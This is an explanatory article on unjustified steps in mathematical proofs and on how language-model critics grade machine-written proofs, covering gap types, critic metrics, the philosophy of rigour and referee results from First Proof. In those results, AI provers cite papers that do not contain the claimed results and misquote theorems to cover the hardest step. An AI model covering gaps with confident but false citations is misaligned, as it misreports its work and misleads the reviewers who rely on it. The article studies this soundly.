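# Unjustified steps in mathematical reasoning and why language-model critics accept them

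## What is an unjustified step, and how does a model critic judge it?

An unjustified step in a mathematical proof is one whose conclusion does not follow from what the proof has already established, and for which the author gives no sufficient argument. The conclusion may still be true. Mathematicians have complained about such steps for centuries, mockingly calling the habit "hand-waving" or "proof by intimidation". The subject now matters in AI research because language models write many proofs and other language models check them. The checking models often accept unjustified steps, and they sometimes reject sound proofs for harmless omissions.

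A proof is a chain of statements that runs from the assumptions of a problem to the claim being proved. Each step adds one new statement and the reason it follows. To filter out incomplete machine-written solutions, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) requires each step to follow from the problem statement, a previous step or a standard mathematical fact. That works as a first test of a justified step, though it leaves room for judgement about what is standard, and for whom. A proof can acceptably omit a detail that the intended reader can supply by routine work. It has a genuine gap when it depends on a missing argument that the reader cannot supply that way.

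### A true claim with a bad reason

For any step, we can ask whether the claim is true and whether the author has shown it. People often confuse these questions, so here is a case where the answers differ.

A solver is asked to prove that $a+b+c\ge 3$ for positive numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $abc=1$, and writes: "By symmetry the minimum is at $a=b=c$. Then all three equal 1, so the minimum is 3."

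The claim is true. The numbers 2, 1 and 1/2 add up to 3.5, the numbers 4, 1/2 and 1/2 add up to 5, and no other choice gives a sum below 3. But the reason given for it is invalid. Symmetry here means that swapping two of the variables leaves the problem unchanged. So if the sum is smallest at some point $(p,q,r)$, it is just as small at $(q,p,r)$, but this does not imply that $p=q$.

Applying the same sentence to another problem shows the fault. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are non-negative with $x+y=2$, and we want to minimize $xy$. This problem is also symmetric, but the symmetric point $x=y=1$ gives 1, while $x=0$, $y=2$ gives the true minimum, 0.

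Sometimes the symmetric point is wrong by only a hair. vEnhance (2026), in *An example of a symmetric function with an asymmetric minimum*, built one such case for students applying to an olympiad training programme:

$$f(a,b)=(ab-1)^2+(a-3)^2+(b-3)^2.$$

Setting $a=b$ leads to $a=\sqrt[3]{3}$ and a value of about 6.0198, but the true minimum is 6, at $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. The post leaves the proof as a challenge. One short proof is to expand the expression and regroup it as $f(a,b)=(ab-2)^2+(a+b-3)^2+6$, which is at least 6, with equality exactly when $a+b=3$ and $ab=2$. vEnhance ranks the symmetry claim as the second most common error on those applications and adds that language models make it too. As a sanity check, vEnhance suggests that if every symmetric inequality had its extreme value where the variables are equal, solvers would simply cite that fact on every such problem.

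A correct proof of the original claim takes one line. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM) covers any non-negative numbers: their average is at least the $n$-th root of their product, with equality only when they are all equal. For three numbers,

$$\frac{a+b+c}{3}\ \ge\ \sqrt[3]{abc}=1,$$

so $a+b+c\ge 3$, and $a=b=c=1$ attains the bound.

The symmetry argument can also be repaired, but the repair needs steps that the solver skipped. Suppose $a\neq b$ and replace both by $\sqrt{ab}$. The product stays at 1, and the sum drops by $a+b-2\sqrt{ab}=(\sqrt a-\sqrt b)^2$, which is positive, so no point with two unequal variables can be the minimum. The solver must also show that a minimum exists. Any point with a sum of 3 or less has all three numbers at most 3, and hence all at least 1/9 because their product is 1. A continuous function on such a closed and bounded set has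 a smallest value. Together, these steps show that the minimum is at $a=b=c=1$. In the $xy$ problem, the matching move is to replace both numbers by their average, which raises the product by $(x-y)^2/4$, so the symmetric point there is the maximum.

Weaker versions of the shortcut have been proved. Brilliant's *the uvw method* covers Tejs' theorem. Under this theorem, in certain circumstances, a symmetric expression in three non-negative variables has its maximum or minimum where two variables are equal or one is zero. Citing the theorem and checking its conditions justifies the step, but writing "by symmetry" alone does not.

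Some graders of machine-written proofs build this distinction into their rules. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in solutions by three leading models. A step earned credit only if it was correct and its supporting results were properly stated and applied. A step that said "X follows from Y" earned no credit if Y lacked sufficient support. The symmetry sentence fails under that rule, even if its conclusion is true.

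### Kinds of unjustified step

The plainest kind of unjustified step is the bare assertion, a claim introduced by a phrase such as "it is easy to see", "clearly" or "a numerical check confirms" and given no support. The geneticist Ronald Fisher wrote in 1930 that the formula for what he called reproductive value "is easily seen to be" a certain expression involving many integrals. The biologist Hal Caswell later remarked that he had yet to meet anyone who found it easily seen. Fisher's formula was correct, and Leo Goodman was among those who later proved it, in 1968.

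An unproved lemma is an unjustified step that looks more respectable because the author has stated it separately and perhaps numbered it. Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that every prime one greater than a multiple of four is a sum of two squares ($13=4+9$, $29=4+25$). Euler published a proof about a hundred years later. An argument written in 1700 that relied on Fermat's claim contained an unproved lemma, but the same argument written today would not, because anyone can now cite the theorem. Whether a step is justified, unlike whether it is true, depends on what is already established.

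Unstated assumptions are harder to point to because they don't appear in the text. The classic example is the assumption that a minimum exists. Riemann relied on Dirichlet's principle, which says that among all the functions meeting certain conditions, one makes a particular integral as small as possible. He knew the integral could not fall below a certain bound, and he assumed that some function reaches the lowest value. In 1870 Weierstrass published a similar integral that gets as close to zero as one likes but never reaches it. His example showed that Riemann's reasoning did not establish Dirichlet's principle, though it did not refute the principle itself. Mathematicians then had to find a valid proof.

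Other phrases stand in for a repeated argument. "Similarly" means that an earlier argument carries over with the names changed. For example, someone shows that $x/y$ grows as $x$ grows (for positive numbers) and adds "similarly, it grows with $y$", which is false. "Without loss of generality" means that one case stands in for all the rest. If a statement about $x$ and $y$ stays the same when they trade places, assuming $x\le y$ is harmless. Without a symmetry or some other equivalence, the phrase hides a restriction. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task was to find the smallest $C$ with $x(x-y)(z-x)\le C$ for all $x,y,z$ between 0 and 1. The solution began by assuming, "without loss of generality", that $y=z=1$. In that case the expression is never positive, and the solution correctly found a maximum of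 0 and a minimum of $-4/27$. It then answered $C=4/27$. This is the right constant, attained at $x=2/3$, $y=0$, $z=1$, but the argument doesn't cover that case.

Last, a proof may use a theorem without checking its conditions. AM-GM needs non-negative numbers. If the running example did not require positive numbers, $-1$, $-1$ and $1$ would be allowed because their product is 1, but their sum is only $-1$. A solver may also overlook the condition for equality. For $0<x\le 1$, AM-GM correctly gives $x+4/x\ge 4$, but equality needs $x=2$, so the minimum is not 4 but 5, at $x=1$.

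### What a critic receives and returns

In this literature, a critic is a language model that reads a solution and reports errors or gives a verdict. Papers also call it a verifier, a judge or a grader. The model that wrote the solution is called the prover. The critic is given the problem, the solution and instructions. Some set-ups add a marking scheme or a reference solution.

The critic's output varies between studies. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked the critic for a one-word verdict on the whole proof, correct or incorrect, with an explanation. Human graders had mostly marked these proofs on the olympiad scale from 0 to 7, and for the main results the researchers counted only a 7 as correct. Pandit and colleagues had the critic label every step yes or no, and one bad step made the whole solution bad. In a separate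 task, they asked it to name the first faulty step, or return $-1$ if it found none. They also tested process reward models, which are trained to give each step a numerical score that the researcher turns into a yes or no with a cut-off. These scores are a weak test of justification because, as Pandit and colleagues explain, they estimate whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, and a true claim with a bad reason can easily do that.

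Sheng and colleagues split the judging among five critics, and a solution had to pass all five. One compared the final answer with the known one, and the other four looked for conclusions drawn from special cases, logical gaps, improper rounding and arithmetic slips. The critic for special cases still let through a version of the symmetry error. For an inequality in three non-negative variables, the solution assumed $a=b=c=t$, minimised over $t$ by calculus and presented the result as general. The critic approved this, calling it a general calculus-based method. The calculus was correct, but it covered only the cases where all three variables are equal.

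*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) required critics to judge each of 888 machine-written proofs and give a rationale, which another model compared with an expert's notes. The experts had read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or some added justification would fix. An unjustified step can be either fatal or recoverable.

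### Measuring a critic

A critic can fail by accepting an invalid proof, a missed flaw, or by rejecting a sound one, a false alarm. Suppose it reads 200 proofs, 150 of them valid, with these invented results:

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 135 | 15 (false alarms) | 150 |
| Invalid proofs | 30 (missed flaws) | 20 | 50 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid proofs that the critic accepts, here $135/150=90\%$. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects, here $20/50=40\%$. Plain accuracy would be $155/200$, or 77.5%, which sounds respectable until one notices that a critic accepting everything would score 75% on the same pile. Researchers therefore average the two rates. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary mean, 65% in this example. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

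$$\text{balanced F1}=\frac{2\cdot \text{TPR}\cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}=\frac{2\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.4}{0.9+0.4}\approx 55\%.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two rates, so a critic that does well on only one of them gets a low balanced F1. A critic that accepts everything gets 50% on balanced accuracy and zero on balanced F1. Real critics come close to that. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label individual steps, its balanced accuracy was 56.17 and its balanced F1 only 24.66. These scores imply rates of roughly 98% and 14%. Since the weaker critics in that study marked nearly every step correct, the 14% must be the share of bad steps caught. TNR is the number to look at first when judging how well a critic catches bad steps, and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) treats it as the primary measure of a critic's ability to identify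 incorrect proofs.

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it rejected the symmetry proof because it believed that $2+1+\tfrac12$ is less than 3, it would still be counted as having caught the error. Kong and colleagues report a "rough" score, which considers only the verdict, and a stricter score, which also requires the rationale and the location of the error to match the expert's. Across the models they tested, the average TNR was 12.3 points lower on the stricter score. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3 to 55.1. A TNR computed from verdicts alone therefore probably overstates a critic's ability to find errors by a substantial amount.

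Critics are also often measured by self-consistency, and by precision and recall. Naik and colleagues define self-consistency as the share of proofs on which three runs of the same critic with the same instructions all agree. It measures reliability, so a critic that is consistently wrong can still score high. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses precision and recall, with errors as the items to be detected. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic flags. For whole proofs this equals TNR, which is 40% in the table. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are errors, here $20/35$ or about 57%. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on the mix of good and bad proofs in the test set, so precision figures from different test sets are not directly comparable.

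Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Naik and colleagues use it for a correct proof that is rejected, as does *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026). *QED* (2026), on a system that writes proofs for open problems, uses it for a flawed proof that the verifier accepted. Kong and colleagues follow the same convention as *QED*, warning that a critic trained mostly on bad proofs will lean towards rejection and produce "false negatives", meaning valid proofs that it rejects. *FaithSieve* (2026) gives GPT-5.4, checking 350 olympiad proofs directly, a false-positive rate of 21.57% and a false-negative rate of 4.06%. The model rejected 33 of 153 correct proofs and accepted 8 of 197 incorrect ones, so its TPR is about 78% and its TNR about 96%. A reader used to the *QED* convention would wrongly conclude that it accepted about a fifth of the incorrect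 proofs.

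## Which details may a proof leave out?

TPR and TNR measure how often a critic's verdicts match human labels. To label a proof valid or invalid, people must first decide which missing details to allow, since every proof written for human readers leaves some out. The one-line proof that $a+b+c\ge 3$ for positive $a,b,c$ with $abc=1$ cites AM-GM without proving it. It also doesn't justify multiplying both sides of an inequality by 3, and it takes the arithmetic of real numbers for granted. Anyone likely to read the proof can fill in these details, and writing them out would obscure its main idea. Fully detailed proofs are also very long. In *Principia Mathematica* (1910), where Whitehead and Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic, the proposition that leads to $1+1=2$ comes after more than 350 pages.

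Whether an omission is harmless also depends on the task. For example, the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, because the number can be written as $2k+1$, its square is $4k(k+1)+1$, and one of $k$ and $k+1$ is even. A researcher can use this fact without proving it, but a student whose homework is to prove it can't leave out the argument, since that is the whole exercise.

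### The formal ideal

In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Checking one takes no insight, so computers can do it. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) describes a standard view of rigour, on which an ordinary proof is acceptable if someone could translate it into a formal one, and may leave out any lines the translator could restore. Hamami calls this view almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians and suspects the influence of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under a collective name. Bourbaki held that finishing the translation took only patience.

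This view correctly rules out the symmetry argument. "By symmetry the minimum is at $a=b=c$" can't be shorthand for a formal derivation, because the same argument would then prove that $xy$ with $x+y=2$ has its minimum at $x=y=1$, which is where it has its maximum.

The difficulty is how much a translator may add when turning an informal proof into a formal one. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to more than a hundred pages. If a translator could supply all of them, the sentence "this is obvious" would count as an abbreviated proof of the theorem. The translation therefore has to be routine, and what counts as routine depends on who is translating. Bourbaki concedes this in describing how authors repair a doubtful text. They move it closer to a formal one and stop when mathematicians generally feel that "it would be superfluous to go any further in this direction".

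Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, raises a different objection. He argues that informal proofs depend on their content as well as their logical form. If he is right, formalising a proof can mean replacing it with a different one. Suppose a reader accepts a step by picturing one curve sliding over another. To formalise that step for proof-checking software, for example, someone would have to find a new argument for the same conclusion. The formal proof would show that the conclusion is true, but it would be weaker evidence that the original step was sound.

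### A reader who can fill the hole

The main alternative starts from the reader, which raises the question of who does the omitted work. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguished gaps that look alike on the page. An author leaves an enthymematic gap when they have all the steps in mind but write down only some of them. They leave an untraversed gap when they never work through the steps, usually because the steps look safe. Fallis's hardest case is a gap that no mathematician has worked through.

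Mathematicians accept some proofs with gaps, and Fallis used this to defend probabilistic arguments. To argue that a huge number is prime, for example, one can run a randomised test on it many times. Each pass makes it less likely that the number is composite, though no pass rules it out. Fallis argued that if mathematicians reject such arguments because they fall short of a complete deduction, they should also reject many proofs they accept.

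The best reply comes from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who holds that an acceptable proof must be transferable. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, defines this to mean that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem from the proof and prior knowledge alone. A reader who doubts a skipped step can work it out, whereas a reader who doubts the randomised test has to trust that the author drew the numbers at random. Fallis is still partly right, because a reader who could work out a skipped step may never do so, and then accepts the theorem because the step looks easy. Refereeing helps to the extent that referees work through the doubtful steps.

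De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, requires a proof to be shareable. Suitably trained people must be able to grasp its content and correctness from a written version, which may skip steps. She prefers this to the older requirement that a proof be convincing, since a sound proof may not convince an untrained reader and a faulty one can convince experts. Her example is Wiles, who announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. A significant gap came to light a few months later, and he needed a year of work with Richard Taylor to repair it. De Toffoli calls an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts a "simil-proof". In her account, a simil-proof that its author can defend to peers can justify belief in the theorem, even though it may turn out not to be a proof. Mathematicians then rely on open scrutiny to find the simil-proofs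 that are not proofs.

One worry is that this lets the experts of the day decide where the line falls. If an omission were acceptable whenever experts were content with it, the gap in Wiles's argument would have been acceptable for a few months and then unacceptable. De Toffoli avoids this problem by distinguishing proofs from simil-proofs. The experts' impression can justify a belief, but it can't turn a bad argument into a proof. However, nobody can apply her definition of proof directly, because it refers to an idealised mathematician with the right training. She allows that for some arguments the only such person is the author, and suggests Shinichi Mochizuki's argument for the abc conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, as a possible case.

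Authors take time to learn which details their readers can fill in. For *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen interviewed a talented PhD student and his supervisor. The two spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft.

### Do mathematicians agree about where the line is?

If the details a proof may leave out depend on the reader, competent readers may disagree about which ones those are. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Keith Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them. The mathematicians combined formal reasoning with informal arguments and examples, and they read differently depending on whether the author was a student or a mathematician.

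In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) gave 109 research-active mathematicians the same short argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted the argument kept their verdict after seeing a reason other mathematicians gave for rejecting it. One argument can't show how often experts disagree, but this result suggests that these mathematicians disagreed partly because they gave the same objection different weight, and not only because some had overlooked it.

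Other disagreements arise simply because one reader spots a hole and another doesn't, and more readers help with these. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, note that many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it. They argue that each extra check makes a substantial error less likely, because experts check in different ways. When readers see the same hole but disagree about whether it matters, adding more readers only produces a split vote.

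Greiffenhagen drew on 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals and more than 100 referee reports and other letters. He found that people involved in peer review sometimes disagree about whether an argument is a proof, and in particular about whether its gaps are substantial.

### Olympiad marks and referee reports

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives a model grader a version of the olympiad scale in its prompt. A complete and fully rigorous solution earns a 7, and a sound core argument with minor calculation errors or small gaps in logic earns a 6. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a country's team leader and the host's coordinators agree on each score and can argue over doubtful cases.

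Journal referees recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, used a version of these categories to grade AI systems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten research problems that the contributors had solved but not published. They ran four systems on the problems and recruited 30 expert referees, who met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to at least two referees. One system returned nothing on one problem because of service errors at a model provider, which left 39 solutions.

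Each solution received one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions (a few errors that are easy to correct), major revisions (a flaw that takes significant work to fix), or rejection (a strategy that is not clearly salvageable). The first two ratings counted as a pass. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* compared this threshold to the journal verdict "accept with minor revisions" and called the threshold somewhat murky.

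Some referees also found the boundaries unclear and asked the editors about them. The editors said that a solution with a mathematical error or gap needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident that a mathematician who knows the field could fix the problem, so confident that nobody would need to review the correction. Otherwise it needed major revisions. They added that a comprehensible and correct solution could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

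This test is close to a second notion in D'Alessandro's paper, where he calls a proof fixable if other experts can correct its mistakes. First Proof also required the fix to be so safe that nobody would need to check it. In one respect, the pass mark is more lenient than the idea of an acceptable omission, since it also allows small errors.

The referees' comments show how the amount of repair work affected the decisions:

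| Solution | What was missing | Work needed to supply it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 2, UCLA system | The reason for one unclear step | Very little, since the step follows at once from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks | Minor revisions |
| Problem 10, ProofCouncil | Part of a definition and the reasons for several computations | Two days to a week for an expert to fix everything, by one referee's estimate | Major revisions |
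| Problem 8, ProofCouncil | A proof of a key claim | Substantial work, though the referees thought the claim was probably true | Reject |
| Problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | A proof of a comparison lemma | Possibly very hard, since the lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture | Reject |

In the last two rows, the solution cited the literature for the missing result, but the cited sources did not contain it. A citation can be a legitimate way to omit a proof, so a wrong one is easy to overlook. On Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if its conclusion held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere" (except on a set of measure zero). The misquoted theorem covered the central difficulty of the problem, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. On Problem 4, the same model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove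 and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it. Models also overstate the published results they cite, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees often found the routine parts of a solution worked out meticulously and the hardest steps passed over, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments". One solution to Problem 9 explained that $(d-1)-b=d-b-1$. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to whether it leaves out something important.

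### How the referees handled borderline cases

ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 stated a key claim as a known fact, but one of its citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject it, and spent a long time looking for a way to prove the claim. They came up with some ideas, but the editors rejected the solution.

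On Problem 10, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a paper for the main technical result without indicating how to apply it. One referee placed the solution between major revisions and rejection, saying that the approach works but that filling in the details is "by no means obvious or routine". All three referees settled on major revisions because the rest of the strategy was coherent. The two cases seem to have differed in whether the referees could see how to repair the proof. Both solutions failed, so neither debate affected the number of passes.

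The referees were willing to read solutions charitably when they were closer to passing. The UCLA system's solution to Problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement, found the mathematics correct on that reading, and passed the solution with minor revisions. On Problem 2, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a paper for a smooth construction, but the paper's construction is less smooth. The referees chose not to lower its rating, because the reference was easy to fix.

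According to the editors' summaries, the referees all made the same recommendation for more than half of the 39 solutions. This is more agreement than the calculus experiment would suggest. But many of the solutions were far from borderline, since some were attempted proofs of false statements and others were presented as partial. The referees could also ask each other mathematical questions, so their judgements weren't fully independent.

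The editors rated 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions on 12 and major revisions on 3, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed six. Scientific American gave its score as six or seven and attributed the uncertainty to borderline answers. Abouzaid and colleagues' results point to another source of uncertainty, because ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6, where the organisers thought it would plausibly have earned the top rating.

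First Proof changed its grading for the third batch, released in October 2026. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Incorrect solutions could get negative marks for correctness, while blank answers and admitted partial results got zero. A solution that covers a gap with a confident citation can therefore score lower than one that admits the gap. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that two or three referees scored each solution's correctness from $-1$ to 1. A solution needed an average of at least 0.5 to pass, so one with scores of 1, 1 and $-1$ would fail with an average of one third.

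ProofCouncil passed on nine of the ten problems this time, GPT-6 Astra on seven, and the other three systems on four, three and none. A proof could still pass with minor, easily corrected errors. The survey advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

### What a "valid" label records

An expert label shows whether a solution looked like a proof to two or three qualified people applying a particular threshold. In De Toffoli's terms, it identifies simil-proofs. Changing only the threshold can change the label. In First Proof's second batch, 5 of 39 solutions (13%) pass if we count only the essentially flawless ones as valid, and 17 (44%) pass if we also count those needing minor revisions. The share with sound mathematics lies between these figures, because several of the minor revisions concerned only citations or exposition.

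The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Naik and colleagues counted a proof as valid only if it scored a full 7. An olympiad proof that lost one mark for a small gap is therefore invalid in their data, though a First Proof referee could well have passed it. A critic that accepts this proof could be scored as right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

Marginal proofs also limit how high a critic can score. Suppose a test set has 50 proofs labelled invalid, and a second competent panel would have passed 10 of them. A critic that agrees with the second panel on every proof gets a true negative rate (TNR) of 80%, even though the 10 "missed flaws" are differences of opinion between the panels. Training a critic on the first panel's labels also teaches it that panel's preferences about which details a proof may omit.

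This matters most in small test sets. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* builds one from the second batch's referee reports. After dropping one error-ridden system and some other solutions, it has 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Changing the label on one correct proof could move a critic's TPR by as much as a third. The paper also uses 24 errors from the referees' reports as ground truth. If a critic finds a real gap that the referees overlooked or didn't think worth mentioning, the finding counts as a false positive and lowers the critic's precision.

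One partial remedy is to state which reader a proof is being graded for. *QEDBench* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, has one rubric modelled on undergraduate grading and another that assumes common expert knowledge. Its human experts also score proofs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, which lets them mark a proof as nearly complete. Another remedy is to publish the objections along with the verdicts. First Proof released its referee reports, so anyone who prefers a stricter or looser threshold can check the gap and relabel the proof.

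## How are model critics told where the line lies?

First Proof's referees could ask the editors what a rating meant, but a critic usually has only its prompt, so the prompt has to specify which omissions count as errors. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compares grading prompts on 204 competition proofs, using the same model and taking the majority verdict of five runs. With a general-purpose prompt, about 18% of the proofs the model accepted were valid, compared with about 58% with a prompt written for proofs.

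Model critics and the people who label proofs for benchmarks both follow written rules. Most of these rules consider whether the rest of the proof depends on the doubtful step and whether a reader could supply the missing argument. The rules still differ on how to judge particular steps, including "by symmetry the minimum is at $a=b=c$".

### False steps and unsupported steps

Some prompts don't mention missing support. Pandit and colleagues told their critics that a step is correct if its content is correct and it is "logically consistent with all previous steps" and with the problem. A true claim is consistent with every other true claim, whatever reason the solver gives for it. Under a literal reading of this prompt, the symmetry claim is a correct step.

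Their human annotators had a longer rule, which required every conclusion to be deducible from earlier correct steps and counted a step with an "unfounded logical leap" as incorrect. The benchmark therefore scores critics against a standard missing from their prompt. Strong critics may apply that standard anyway, but some of the missed flaws on this benchmark could come from the prompt. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* used the same prompt for its baseline critic on these solutions, so some of the flaws that critic missed could also come from the prompt.

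In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) explicitly tell the critic to classify each issue in a solution as a critical error or a justification gap. The critic is part of a pipeline in which one model writes a solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem, then checks and revises it in a loop. The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025. A critical error "breaks the logical chain of the proof", through a fallacy or a factual mistake such as $2+3=6$. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is "incomplete, hand-wavy, or lacks sufficient rigor", such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that the swap is allowed.

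The class of a flaw determines what the critic does next. After a critical error, it skips the later steps that rely on the error but still checks independent parts, such as other cases. After a justification gap, it writes that it will assume the step's conclusion and continues checking. This is sensible for a missing argument because the writer learns whether anything else is wrong.

The symmetry step fits both classes. It is a gap because its conclusion is correct but its argument is hand-wavy, and it is a fallacy because symmetry doesn't imply that the variables are equal. Huang and Yang's example of a fallacy is concluding $A-C>B-D$ from $A>B$ and $C>D$, and that conclusion can also be true by luck, since $10>1$ and $2>1$ give $8>0$. So a true conclusion doesn't show which class a step belongs to. The choice doesn't affect the verdict on the short symmetry proof, because the critic may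 call a solution correct "only if every step is rigorously justified". In a long proof, the critic would check everything after the symmetry claim if it called the step a gap, and skip it if it called the step a fallacy.

Outside the prompt, Huang and Yang also distinguish major from minor gaps, and they reject a solution that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps. They admit that minor gaps "may not even be well defined", because a minor gap can also be seen as a concise argument. Their pipeline can tolerate this vagueness because a complaint about a trivial omission leads to at most one revision, and an optional review step can delete the complaint. When a critic's verdict is final, no later revision or review can make up for such a complaint.

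### Does the proof depend on the step?

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most explicit version of both tests. One model lists possible errors in a solution, and another decides whether each one is real. The first model should report a gap at a suspicious step only if the step is "load-bearing", meaning that the proof breaks without it, and a competent reader could not supply the missing justification "using standard methods only".

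Whether the proof depends on a step is the easier question, since a critic can delete the step and look at what is left. Under Nie and colleagues' rules, errors in side remarks don't count, and neither do mistakes that the solution later corrects or never uses. The proof clearly depends on the symmetry claim, because only $1+1+1=3$ is left without it.

Kong and colleagues use the same idea to define a fatal error, and one of their examples is "an unjustified implication that is essential to the argument". They show how an expert applied this to a model's proof that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The model showed that any shortest curve must have constant curvature, and so must be a circle, and then concluded that the circle is shortest. The statement is true, but the model never showed that a shortest curve exists, so the expert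 marked the final step as fatal. Riemann made the same kind of assumption about Dirichlet's principle, and the symmetry proof makes it too. The expert marked an earlier mix-up between two sign conventions as recoverable.

Pandit and colleagues use no dependence test. Their annotators record every error "no matter how minor", and they count any step that builds on a wrong step as wrong. Missing cases need a special rule because there is no text to mark. If the whole proof omits a case, the annotators mark its last step as incorrect. If an intermediate result omits one, they mark the step that states the result. The instructions give the example of a proof about all real numbers that treats positives and negatives separately but covers only the integers in the positive case. That split also leaves out zero, which suggests how easily a missing case can escape notice.

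### Could the reader supply the argument?

The prompt's general test and one of its listed examples conflict on the symmetry step. A competent reader can repair the step by proving $a+b+c\ge 3$ in one line with AM-GM, a standard method, so by the two questions alone, the error finder should let it pass. But the prompt also lists gaps that the error finder should flag, including an unjustified "by symmetry" where the solver hasn't established the reduction.

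The conflict comes from the phrase "fill in the missing justification". AM-GM proves the claim but doesn't use the solver's symmetry idea, so a reader who uses AM-GM is replacing the argument rather than completing it. If any proof of the claim counted as a repair, a reader who could solve the problem could repair every solution that ends with the right statement.

Nie and colleagues give their second model, the validator, a stricter version of the test. It labels each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial, under a separate written policy for each benchmark. For problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, a gap can be minor only if the intended argument remains correct, the problem did not explicitly ask for the omitted detail, and a competent reader could supply it "without changing the method or conclusion". The symmetry step fails all three conditions. For Pandit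 and colleagues' solutions, the policy applies an olympiad standard, under which a missing or invalid nontrivial argument is substantial even if the final answer is right, while missing routine details are minor.

The policy for research problems from First Proof is much looser. A gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives "a coherent mathematical route to it", even if the omitted lemma is nontrivial and a reader couldn't readily prove it. An issue is substantial only if it is something like a false claim, an invalid inference or a specific obstacle that the validator has verified. Under this policy, the symmetry step is a substantial issue if the error finder describes it as an "invalid inference", but a minor one if the error finder describes it as a "true claim with too little explanation".

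The validator's general instructions favor the lenient reading. Under them, a missing derivation shows at most a gap, and a counterexample counts only if it meets every assumption of the claim it attacks. A validator that applied this rule literally could reject the natural counterexample to the symmetry inference, minimizing $xy$ with $x+y=2$, because its function and constraint are different. Nie and colleagues also instruct their two models to lean in opposite directions. When a step that the argument depends on clearly lacks its justification, the error finder should "err toward flagging", whereas the validator should treat a false alarm as worse than a missed flaw.

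Solutions often say that a result follows by an argument similar to an earlier one. Pandit and colleagues apply a different test to these omitted arguments, requiring annotators to check that the new case meets the earlier argument's assumptions and that the same computation applies. If so, the step is correct. Suppose a solution proves that $x+1/x\ge 2$ for positive $x$ and adds "similarly, $x+1/x\le -2$ for negative $x$". An annotator sets $y=-x$, sees that $y+1/y\ge 2$, and passes the step.

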